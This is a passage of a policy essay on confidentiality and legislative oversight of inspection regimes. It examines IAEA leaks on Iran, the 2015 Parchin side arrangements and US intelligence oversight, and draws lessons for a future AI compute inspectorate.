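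A proof also gives an accountability forum nothing to question beyond the proof itself. Parliament might want to know why inspectors waited three months before visiting the data centre, or why they never visited a similar building in a friendlier country. Cryptographic commitments could preserve the relevant records, but somebody would still have to read them and question the director.

Finally, proofs work only if inspectors know about the chips and the owners agree to take part. No proof could have replaced the tip that led the inspectors to the data centre, so the inspectorate would still need to keep informants' names secret. Developers can also refuse to be tested. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Enclaves would weaken the excuse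 that testing puts a model's weights at risk, but only a law, or a treaty with an inspectorate to apply it, can require a developer to be tested.

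## Do leaks make states stop cooperating? The IAEA and Iran, 2005 to 2026

Inspectors who see only the answer to an agreed question have little to leak, but the IAEA's inspectors see far more. For over two decades, journalists have obtained the agency's confidential reports on Iran, often before the governments on its Board have met to discuss them. These leaks gave Iran a reason to stop cooperating long ago. It complained, made threats and cut back its cooperation, but it kept admitting inspectors to its main nuclear plants until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the plants.

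### What Iran complained about

By September 2005 the IAEA had spent about two years investigating nuclear work that Iran had not told it about. Iran gave its side in a long note, which the agency circulated as INFCIRC/657, *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). One complaint was that the director general's reports had "always" reached Western media before the Board met.

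Iran gave examples of leaks. Inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant in Natanz, and Iran had explained that they came from second-hand equipment bought abroad. The laboratory results reached the press while the agency was still checking that explanation. The agency later reported that the evidence tended to support it for most of the particles. In June 2005 a confidential report on Iran's plutonium research also reached journalists before the Board heard it.

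Iran also feared that the information would help somebody attack it. In the note, Iran asked the agency to remember the threat to nuclear sites from Israel and armed opposition groups. It complained that details of military sites had already got out, and argued that the agency should bear this in mind when asking to visit more of them.

However, Iran did not object to all publication. The same note argued that the director general's reports could be shorter because all the earlier ones were on the agency's website.

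Iran's demands had hardened by February 2021, when its ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote the letter that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954. He objected to the detail in the agency's written reports and to how much it told diplomats in technical briefings. Over 1,000 people could read the reports on GovAtom, the agency's website for member governments, including some who had left their diplomatic missions but still had working accounts. Gharibabadi wanted only the Board's members to receive them. He also accused former staff of breaking confidentiality and asked for an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, though the letter gives no example of a disclosure by him.

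Some of the letter's thirteen proposals are reasonable, such as a regular public account of how the agency protects information. Another would require Iran's consent before the agency could publish reports on its work there, which would give the inspected state control over what the public learns about its own inspection.

### The agency's answers

The agency's leaders have not defended the leaks. In 2005 Iran acknowledged that Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, shared its concern and had told staff to follow the rules, but Iran saw no results. The Iranian news agency Tasnim reported in *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023) that the current director general, Rafael Grossi, said at a news conference in Tehran that he gets frustrated when reports leak before their official release.

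Grossi can discipline his own staff, but he has no power over a diplomat who forwards a document to a reporter, so tighter rules for inspectors would not prevent leaks from embassies. Gharibabadi himself thought either the website or the member states might be responsible.

The leaks have continued. On Friday 13 November 2026 the agency sent member states a confidential report on Iran, and news agencies quoted it the same day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's worry about a plant at Isfahan that its inspectors have never seen. The Associated Press also had a copy, and its story appears in Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The Board discussed Iran the following Thursday, so Iran could have made the same complaint it made in 2005.

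The Board's votes also leak. In June 2026 it voted on Iran behind closed doors, and the reporter Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) gave the full count in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, citing anonymous diplomats.

Some of this material eventually becomes public officially. The Board can derestrict a report, which means formally deciding to make it public. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) is still marked "For official use only" on its first page, but anyone can read it on the agency's website. A report on Iran by the IAEA (2011) is also available as a UN Security Council document. Iran objects to these releases as well, because it believes the Board needs its consent. Leaking such a report makes it public sooner and at a time the Board did not choose, but does not reveal anything that would have stayed secret permanently.

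### What Iran did after earlier leaks

In the 2005 note, Iran boasted of how much access it was giving inspectors. It said they had spent more than 1,300 working days in the country in two years and had made over 20 visits under the Additional Protocol, many at two hours' notice or less. It had also let them into military sites, which it considered more than its agreement required. If leaks made states stop cooperating, Iran should have reduced its cooperation after the worst leaks.

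In December 2020 Reuters obtained a confidential IAEA report that Iran planned to install more advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz. Gharibabadi promised serious legal action over the leak, according to Tasnim's *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report* (2020). In October 2021 a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization warned that Iran would review its dealings with the IAEA if the disclosures continued. He added that safeguards activities would go on anyway, according to *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021) from the state news agency IRNA.

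A more embarrassing leak reached the press in early 2023. Inspectors had arrived unannounced at the underground Fordow plant and found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iran replied that an inspector had reported the change inadvertently and that the two sides had already settled the matter. Iran did not close the plant to inspectors.

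Iran cut back its cooperation several times in these years, mostly in response to votes and sanctions. In February 2006 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the Board voted to report it to the Security Council. In 2007, after new UN sanctions, it suspended its promise to tell the agency about new plants as soon as it decided to build them. It applied the protocol again from 2016, under its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021. Parliament had passed the law requiring it to stop shortly before the Natanz leak, in response to American sanctions and within days of the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. In June 2022 Iran removed agency cameras in a dispute over another Board resolution criticizing it.

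Iran did once give a leak as its reason for restricting inspectors. In June 2010 it barred two of them, saying that they had reported untrue information and disclosed it before its official release. The agency stood by the two, and other inspectors went on visiting Iran's plants.

Leaks may also have had an indirect effect. Iran argued in 2005 that an unfinished laboratory analysis became "fuel for political confrontation" once newspapers reported it. If that is right, leaks helped produce the votes and sanctions that Iran later reacted to. Nobody can say how much they contributed, because the governments that pressed for those votes would have read the same reports anyway.

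### The strikes and the suspension

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran declared the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on the 13th, but Israel began bombing that morning. Over twelve days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be working.

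Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting nuclear facilities among other targets. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the damaged sites. In August Iran's atomic chief, Mohammad Eslami, set a new condition that the agency must first have an approved procedure for inspecting in wartime, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear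 sites until new protocol established* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, which the bombing had not damaged, on 12 to 15 September and inspected nothing else in Iran that quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency still does not know what has happened to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

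### Did the inspectors help the bombers?

Iranian officials have accused Grossi of helping the attackers. In November 2026 Eslami told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had become one of Iran's enemies and was passing information to its other enemies. Neither Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) nor Anadolu Agency's *İran*, which gives more of the interview, reports any evidence from Eslami. The IAEA did not immediately respond.

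Iran has better evidence for a narrower charge, that Grossi disclosed safeguards information without authorization. Its mission in Vienna protested that he had told interviewers where its nuclear material was, according to the Iranian news agency IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. He had said that the 60 per cent uranium was still there, some of it under rubble and some not. In March 2026, during the war, he also said publicly that the agency believed a significant amount of it was in the tunnels at Isfahan. A government that distrusts the inspectors could reasonably ask why he made that public. But the attackers had already bombed those tunnels in 2025, so he was not pointing them to a new target.

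The locations of the main plants were not secret either. Iran's public note of 2005 discusses Natanz and the conversion plant at Isfahan at length. Inspectors could have told an attacker more about what was inside, such as where workers stored the material, but nobody has published evidence that they did. The new plant at Isfahan weakens Eslami's argument, because the agency told its members in November that it does not know exactly where the plant is, so it could not have passed on the exact location.

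A related accusation is that the agency's reports gave the attackers an excuse. Tariq Rauf, a former senior official at the agency, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that this is not at all accurate, and that people believe it because an attack twice came soon after a report. He offers no proof, and his past work there may bias him. But he acknowledges a related weakness. Governments give the agency intelligence that it cannot verify for itself, on condition that it does not show the material to the accused state. Iran therefore has to answer charges without seeing the intelligence behind them, which would make many governments suspicious of the inspectors even if no report ever leaked.

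### Leaks, bombs or something to hide?

Leaks are the weakest explanation for the present breakdown. They went on for twenty years without stopping inspections, and the reasons Iran gave for the 2025 law concerned the strikes. In 2021, when the dispute was about confidentiality, Iran asked for better confidentiality, but it now asks mainly for an end to American threats and for a wartime procedure. Iran does still raise confidentiality. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the agency to stress that nobody should disclose or misuse what inspectors know.

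The strikes fit the timing much better, since access to the damaged plants ended the day the bombing began. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued at the November Board meeting that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Both Najafi's argument and Grossi's view can be true, because Iran may fear another attack on a plant that inspectors could safely enter.

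Iran may also simply not want anyone to count its uranium. The Board found Iran non-compliant before the bombing, Iran had changed the Fordow plant without notice, and it has not accounted for the stockpile even on paper. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran answers that it will resume its duties in full when legal and practical conditions allow.

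Inspectors' visits to Bushehr do not show whether Iran's government is afraid of attack or hiding something, because it would let them in either way. The reactor there burns Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, so Iran has little to hide at the site, and nobody has bombed it.

The strikes most likely caused the break in cooperation, and Iran's wish to keep its stockpile uncertain has probably helped prolong it. Leaks matter more now than they did before the war, because the attackers could learn from a report on a bombed plant what had survived. Judging by the agency's recent record, that report would be in the newspapers within a day. Iran could refuse inspection for that reason even if the earlier leaks had never bothered it much.

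### What twenty years of leaks can prove

Iran's record is strong evidence against the simple claim that inspection collapses when confidentiality fails. But Iran could not easily leave. It had been bound by a safeguards agreement since the 1970s, and withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required that agreement, would have looked like an announcement that it meant to build a bomb. A government deciding whether to sign a new agreement on AI would not be bound in this way and could stay out after seeing Iran's experience, though Iran's case cannot show how many governments would.

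It is also hard to tell how much cooperation leaks prevent. In 2005 Iran linked leaks to its reluctance to give inspectors access to military sites, and the agency was then still waiting to return to one of them, Parchin. After leaks, a state may keep allowing required inspections but stop offering voluntary cooperation. Iran may also have told inspectors less than it would have if it had trusted them, and there is no record of what a state chose not to mention.

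The leaks also benefited the public, though not Iran. Without them and the Board's own releases, people outside governments would have known little about the changes at Fordow or the missing uranium until officials chose to tell them. An AI inspectorate that sent its reports to a thousand diplomats should expect leaks too, and the owner of a data centre that a rival might bomb would have the same reason as Iran to worry about what those reports contain.

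## Can legislatures see confidential inspection agreements? The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

The IAEA's reports on Iran usually reach the newspapers, but the agency guards the documents that set out how its inspectors will work at a particular site more closely. One such document is a separate arrangement, a confidential text in which an inspectorate and a state set out how they will carry out a public agreement. In 2015 the US Congress asked to read two separate arrangements before deciding what to do about the Iran nuclear deal, but it never officially received either.

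### The deal and the law

On 14 July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China promised to lift sanctions in return. The same day the IAEA and Iran signed a "Road-map" that set an end-of-year deadline for settling the agency's old questions about whether Iran had worked on a bomb.

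The IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015) is short and consists mostly of deadlines. Iran had to send written explanations by 15 August, the two sides had to finish their technical work by 15 October, and the agency had to deliver a final assessment by 15 December. The Road-map refers to two separate arrangements for the methods, one covering the outstanding questions in general and the other covering Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon. In Pozen's terms, the arrangements were shallow secrets from the first day, since anybody who read the Road-map knew they existed.

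Congress had prepared for the deal two months earlier by passing the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*. The act required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it, and barred him from lifting Congress's sanctions during the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Procedures in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) explains that the review normally lasted 30 days, but 60 if the papers arrived between 10 July and 7 September, as the papers for this deal did.

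The law defined "agreement" broadly to include political commitments as well as binding ones, annexes, "side agreements, implementing materials, documents, and guidance," and any related future agreements.

### Why Congress did not get the texts

Three days after the signing, two Republican opponents of the deal, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, met IAEA officials in Vienna. According to a statement from Cotton's office, the officials told them that the agency would not show the arrangements to Congress, the public or even the governments that had negotiated the JCPOA. Cotton, Pompeo and the Republican leaders of both chambers then wrote to President Barack Obama. They argued that his administration had known about the law during the negotiations and was therefore responsible for obtaining the texts.

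At a hearing on 5 August, Senator Bob Corker, who had helped to write the law, put the question to Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator. *The Implications of Sanctions Relief Under the Iran Agreement* (2016), the Senate Banking Committee's transcript, records her answer: "We do not have the documents". She explained that the IAEA treated them as confidential, just as it refuses to show other countries its arrangements with the United States. She and her experts had seen provisional versions because the agency wanted to go over technical details with them during the talks, but she had not seen the final ones. She offered to tell all the senators what she knew at a classified briefing that afternoon.

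Corker was annoyed, partly because he and his colleagues had spent four days with the administration making sure that the law asked only for documents the administration could deliver. Nobody seems to have considered that the most contested documents might not belong to the administration.

The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, spoke to the Foreign Relations Committee behind closed doors for about an hour that day, at the senators' invitation. Afterwards, in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Statement to Media* (2015), he said that he was legally obliged to protect safeguards confidentiality. *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial* (2015), an article on a freedom of information website, quotes a blunter explanation. If he broke a promise of confidentiality, he said, "No country will share information with us." An IAEA spokesman added that the agency had hundreds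 of similar arrangements with other states and that Iran was no exception.

Corker, the committee's chair, told reporters that it was "not a reassuring meeting" and that most members had left more worried than before, HuffPost reported. In Bovens's terms, the senators received some information and could ask questions, but could not impose consequences, because Amano answered to the IAEA's Board. They also could not check his description against the text.

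The deal's supporters thought the demand was a mistake. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, July 23* called it unrealistic and warned that it would harm the IAEA's integrity. Amano's argument is reasonable, since a director general who made exceptions for the most powerful member would soon have trouble with the others. But it explains only why he could not release the texts on his own authority. Iran could have agreed to let the senators read them, but an Iranian member of parliament warned the agency not to disclose anything.

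### The Parchin draft

Two weeks later the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the Parchin arrangement. Its reporter could not keep a copy but had transcribed the whole text, and two anonymous officials said the draft did not differ from the final version. Under the draft, which is less than a page long, Iran would give the agency photographs and videos of places both sides had agreed on, "taking into account military concerns". It would also supply environmental samples, seven from inside one building and others from two points outside the complex, using Iranian equipment and the agency's containers and seals. The director general would then visit as a guest of the government, and the two sides would hold a one-day technical discussion.

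Critics said Iran would be inspecting itself. Amano replied on 20 August, in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (2015), that he was "disturbed" by suggestions that the agency had handed its inspections to Iran. He called the arrangements technically sound and consistent with long practice. But because the arrangements were confidential, he did not say which parts of the published draft were accurate, so his assurance could not settle the argument.

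The transcript called the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic Republic, which could have been a slip by a drafter or the reporter, or a sign of forgery. Events soon made forgery less likely. Iranian staff took the samples in September without inspectors in the room, and Amano and his deputy then visited the building on 20 September, much as the draft had described.

The IAEA directed the sampling from a distance, following the work with video and still cameras and GPS tracking, according to a summary of Erdbrink and Sanger's *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (2015). It then analysed the samples in Vienna. World Nuclear News' *IAEA accesses Iranian site* quotes Amano as confirming "the integrity of the sampling process and authenticity of the samples". Olli Heinonen, the agency's former head of safeguards, was unconvinced and knew of no other case in which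 a country under investigation for possible weapons work had used its own people to collect such samples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015).

Amano and Heinonen could both be right. Cameras, tracking and seals can show that a sample came from the agreed spot and that nobody swapped it. But the agency chose those spots before any of its staff had been inside the building. When Amano went in, he saw signs of recent renovation, and an inspector who had noticed fresh plaster before the sampling might have asked for a swab from somewhere else. To weigh that risk, legislators had to know who would take the samples, and they learned this from a leak.

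The leak also suggests that disclosure would have done little harm. Iran went ahead with the sampling within a month of publication. It had a strong reason to, because the JCPOA required it to complete the Road-map before sanctions were lifted, so the case does not prove that other states would tolerate disclosure. Still, nothing in the draft could help anyone build a weapon, and the only military detail was the location of a site that the agency had discussed publicly for years.

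### The House finds that the law was not met

On 10 September 2015 the House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 for a resolution by Pompeo, according to the House Democratic Cloakroom's *Thursday, September 10, 2015 Daily Floor Review* (2015). Under the reasoning in its text, in the Congressional Record's *Finding That the President Has Not Complied with Section 2* (2015), both arrangements were side agreements under the Review Act because the JCPOA required Iran to carry out the Road-map, which relied on them. The resolution therefore found that the president had not complied, since he had not sent them, and that the review period had not begun.

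Ed Royce, the Republican who opened the debate, argued that Iran would treat Parchin as a precedent whenever inspectors asked to enter another military site. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, answered that American intelligence already knew a great deal about Iran's past weapons work. He thought inspections of present and future activity mattered more, and the JCPOA had different rules for those.

On the wording of the law, the House had the better argument, since it is hard to see how the Parchin text could fall outside "additional materials related thereto". The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, made a similar case and noted that the definition was deliberately sweeping. But the House resolution could not make the text available, and the Senate did not take it up. Senate Democrats also blocked a separate resolution to reject the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear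 Agreement* (2015), the review period ended on 17 September without Congress disapproving the deal, which took effect that autumn.

In December a member introduced another resolution, *HRES 553* (2015), urging the president and the IAEA to submit the same documents. The House could not order the agency or Iran to do so, and the resolution never left committee.

The IAEA circulated its final assessment on 2 December. The agency concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and some afterwards, but that this work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. On Parchin, the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of what the building was for, and Iran's alterations to the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to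 verify what had happened there. The Board closed the investigation on 15 December.

The arrangement that critics called self-inspection produced evidence against Iran, which counts in the agency's favour. It did not restore what the alterations had destroyed, and the assessment had little effect on the deal. As Corker had complained in August, Iran would get sanctions relief whether the report was full or thin, as long as it did what the agency asked.

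### Secrets that came later

In July 2016 a diplomat gave the Associated Press another confidential document, Iran's long-term plan for enriching uranium. It showed how Iran would start installing more advanced centrifuges after the deal's tenth year, which would shorten the time it needed to make enough material for a bomb. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says* notes that the six governments and the IAEA had reviewed the plan, and that members of Congress who asked had heard its substance. The public had known only that the plan existed.

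The State Department (2016) insisted that the document was not secret. Its spokesman, Mark Toner, said that the other powers, the IAEA and Congress all knew about it. A reporter replied that if it wasn't public, it was in some sense secret, and Toner conceded that its contents were new to the public. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the deal, agreed that the plan was not secret because it had always been an acknowledged part of the deal. Both descriptions are accurate, but voters judging the deal in 2015 needed to know what would happen after the tenth year, and much of that information was in the plan.

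The Associated Press believed that the plan was the only text linked to the deal that remained unpublished. Six weeks later, *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) described several more. Albright and Stricker worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that had taken no position on the deal. They reported on decisions by the Joint Commission, in which Iran and the other parties settled disputes about how to apply the deal. The commission had exempted some uranium in waste from the 300-kilogram limit on low-enriched uranium and let Iran keep 19 hot cells larger than the deal's normal limit. It had also let Iran store heavy water, which some reactors use, in Oman while still owning it, although the deal capped Iran's stock at 130 tonnes.

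An official told Albright and Stricker that without these decisions, some of Iran's facilities would have broken the deal's limits on 16 January 2016, the day it came into force. The administration told Congress about the decisions that day, in confidence.

At a State Department (2016) briefing, John Kirby, another spokesman, reminded reporters that the deal made the commission's work confidential unless its members decided otherwise. He said that nobody had loosened Iran's commitments, but would not say whether there had been exemptions. When he said that Iran had stayed below 300 kilograms of "usable" uranium, a reporter pointed out that the deal's limit did not contain that word. Another reporter compared the commission to a judge, who can change a law's effect by interpreting it without altering the text.

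That comparison is the best argument against the commission's secrecy. The commission's decisions settled what counted as a breach, so they resemble the secret reading of the phone-records law more than the Parchin arrangement, which governed how inspectors would gather evidence. A citizen who compared Iran's stockpile with the published limit would have been using the wrong rule.

The parties ended the secrecy in December 2016, less than a month before Donald Trump, a critic of the deal, became president. At the request of the European Union's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, the IAEA circulated eight documents in its *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Her office's letter described them as mere clarifications and did not explain the timing, according to VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities* (2016). IRNA's *Iran publishes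 Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016) reported that Iran's foreign ministry put seven documents on its website the same day.

The Institute for Science and International Security reported that some experts had argued Iran might abandon the deal if such decisions became public. Iran published them itself and kept to the main limits until 2019, the year after the United States withdrew. If the decisions were only clarifications, the parties could have published them a year earlier with little harm.

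### The same demand in Tehran

In Washington the fear was that inspectors would see too little. Iranian legislators have objected to unpublished texts because inspectors might see too much.

In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra inspections it had allowed under the JCPOA. On 21 February 2021, two days before they were due to end, Grossi agreed with Iranian officials in Tehran that the IAEA would keep up "necessary" monitoring for up to three months. Their joint statement referred to a technical annex, which they did not publish. Iran's atomic energy organization said it would store the recordings from certain cameras and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. The next day, members of parliament declared that the understanding broke their law and voted to refer the matter to the judiciary. The government said the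 understanding complied with the law, and Iranians could not judge who was right without seeing the annex.

Something similar happened after the bombing of 2025. Iran's law suspending cooperation with the IAEA set conditions for resuming it, including recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium. On 9 September that year, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections might restart. The text was again not published, and members of parliament asked to see it. Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the arrangement covered every facility in Iran, but Araghchi told Iranians that it gave inspectors no new access for the time being. Three days after the agreement, the American government was still waiting for details, according to Shafaq News' *DOS* (2025). Iran declared the arrangement over in November, before inspectors had returned to the bombed sites.

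When an agreement's text is unpublished, each negotiator can describe it in the way that suits an audience at home. That may help them reach an agreement, but it also means that legislators on both sides vote on a description of the agreement, not its text. JNS's *Iran* reported that in June 2026 Vice President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to let inspectors back in, and a spokesman in Tehran replied that "There is no protocol in this regard".

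### What a legislature can compel

A legislature can give orders to its own government, but not to an international inspectorate that answers to many governments. In the Iranian case, this limit affected what Congress could see more than how much members wanted a document or how broadly they had written the law. The United States sat on the Joint Commission and had copies of its decisions, so the administration could share them with Congress in confidence. Only the IAEA and Iran held the final Parchin arrangement, so Congress received a description instead of the text.

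A legislature may have to wait for a document even when the executive holds it and no inspectorate is keeping it confidential. After the Trump administration reached its memorandum with Iran in June 2026, senators of both parties invoked the Review Act, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). A Republican senator told News From The States that he did not know why the administration had not shared the text even in a classified setting. Congress received the text later that month, as Talking Points Memo's *Congress Receives Iran Deal and Some Senate Republicans Immediately Criticize It* (2026) reported. But a 1 July article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that by relaxing sanctions immediately, the administration was treating the Act as if it did not apply.

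For an AI agreement, the easiest time to settle legislators' access to confidential inspection arrangements is before anyone signs. If the main treaty lets legislators in every member state read these arrangements under agreed conditions, no director general has to break a promise of confidentiality to show them, and no government can refuse on the grounds that it lacks a copy. However, states hosting inspections would know this when they negotiated, and some would probably ask for vaguer arrangements or settle sensitive points orally, which would leave inspectors with less to rely on.

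The inspectorate's head can brief legislators without such a clause. A briefing is quick and releases no document, and members can ask about the inspectors' reasons as well as their rules. But they have to take the speaker's word for the contents. Amano could tell Corker that the Parchin method was sound, but he could not let him check how the text described it.

Letting legislators read an agreement in a secure room solves this problem. In 2015, members of Congress could read the draft Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in a guarded room in the Capitol, where they had to leave their notes behind. An hour would have been plenty of time to read the Parchin arrangement this way. An arrangement for an AI data centre would be longer and more technical, so members would need engineers with security clearances to help them. It might also reveal the building's layout to legislators from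 a rival state. The drafters could put floor plans and network diagrams in an annex for inspectors only, and let legislators read the rules on who takes the measurements, how much notice they give and what the operator may hide.

Legislators could also refuse to approve a deal until they have seen the confidential inspection agreement. This is the strongest remedy because they already have the power to withhold approval, and a government that needs their votes will press the inspectorate and the host state to let them see it. In 2015 the House tried something similar by declaring that the review period had not started, but one chamber could not stop the deal alone. A legislature that refuses must also be willing to lose the inspections. Its leverage mostly ends when it approves the deal, so this remedy would not have covered the Joint Commission's decisions, which came months later.

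A cleared committee can keep reviewing confidential agreements after the vote. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing on the memorandum for the "Gang of Eight", the party and intelligence committee leaders whom presidents brief on the most sensitive matters. He also wanted officials to brief the whole Congress and inform the public. He had reason to ask for all three, because when Toner and Kirby answered questions about secrecy in 2016 by pointing out that Congress knew, voters could not tell from that whether Congress was satisfied.

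## Do cleared overseers find wrongdoing? The record of intelligence oversight

The best evidence of how much it should reassure voters that a committee has seen the secret papers comes from spy agencies. Legislators and judges with clearances have overseen these agencies for about fifty years in the United States and over thirty in Britain. Their record supports some of Sagar's doubts, because a leaker, a reporter or a whistleblower usually discovered the abuses first. But cleared overseers have often been much better at then reading the files and establishing what happened.

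### How the United States, Britain and Denmark oversee spies

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate investigation led by Frank Church found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and opened Americans' letters, and that the FBI had secretly tried to discredit Martin Luther King. The investigation led Congress to create its two permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on requests to spy on people in the United States. The court's judges normally hear only the government's side, and the target almost never learns of the case. Large departments also have inspectors general, who report to Congress. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress added the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members check that counterterrorism policy respects civil liberties.

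In Britain, nine members of the two Houses of Parliament sit on the Intelligence and Security Committee, which examines the agencies' policies, spending and operations. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that can hear secret evidence without the complainant in the room. Under a 2016 law, senior judges called judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them.

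Denmark also has a parliamentary committee, but a board of five experts chaired by a judge does much of the detailed oversight. The board checks whether the intelligence services handle information about people in Denmark lawfully.

### The phone records that 14 judges approved

The phone-records programme is the most awkward case for defenders of cleared oversight. By the time Edward Snowden exposed it in June 2013, 14 judges of the surveillance court had approved it a total of 34 times, and the intelligence committees had known of it for years.

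Committee members who objected could do little. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so, and Clapper apologised only after the leak.

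Other legislators knew even less. Before Congress renewed the law in 2011, the Justice Department sent it a classified description of the programme for every member to read. The House committee held closed briefings but did not circulate the document, and some members later complained that they had voted without knowing what they were renewing.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court depended on the National Security Agency (NSA) to report its own mistakes in its phone records programme because, as Judge Reggie Walton explained in 2013, the court had no capacity to investigate violations itself. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard of suspicion. Walton concluded that a central safeguard had "never functioned effectively", and for several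 months he made the NSA ask permission for each search. The public did not learn of this until 2013. No judge on the court wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was lawful until August 2013, seven years after the court first approved it and two months after it was leaked.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined the programme, using classified documents and briefings. In January 2014 it published a 238-page report recommending that the government end the programme, according to Free Government Information. ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that three of the five members concluded the programme was illegal and largely ineffective. Officials had told Congress that surveillance had helped to stop more than 50 plots. The board found no threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete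 difference to an investigation. Perez (2014) reported that in seven years the records had helped to identify one terrorist, whom investigators would have found anyway.

Perez also pointed out that the board could not make the government change anything. But Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the same law provided for independent lawyers to argue before the surveillance court when a case raises a significant new question.

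The committees could have asked at any time since 2006 what the programme had achieved. Nobody knows whether the board would have challenged the programme without the leak, because it got its first full-time chairman only in May 2013 and studied a programme that newspapers had already described. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the board was simply a better overseer.

### Errors in the Carter Page applications

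The surveillance court refused only 11 of the roughly 33,900 applications it received up to 2012. Critics took this as proof that it approved everything. Walton replied that over three months in 2013 the court's questions led to substantial changes in about a quarter of cases. Both could be true, since a judge can improve an application's wording without being able to tell whether the facts in it are correct.

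In 2016 and 2017 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court gave the FBI permission four times to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee read the secret file and published a memo in February 2018 that accused the FBI of misleading the court. Democrats on the committee read the same file and published a memo denying it. Citizens could not read the file themselves, so they had little to go on but party when deciding which memo to believe.

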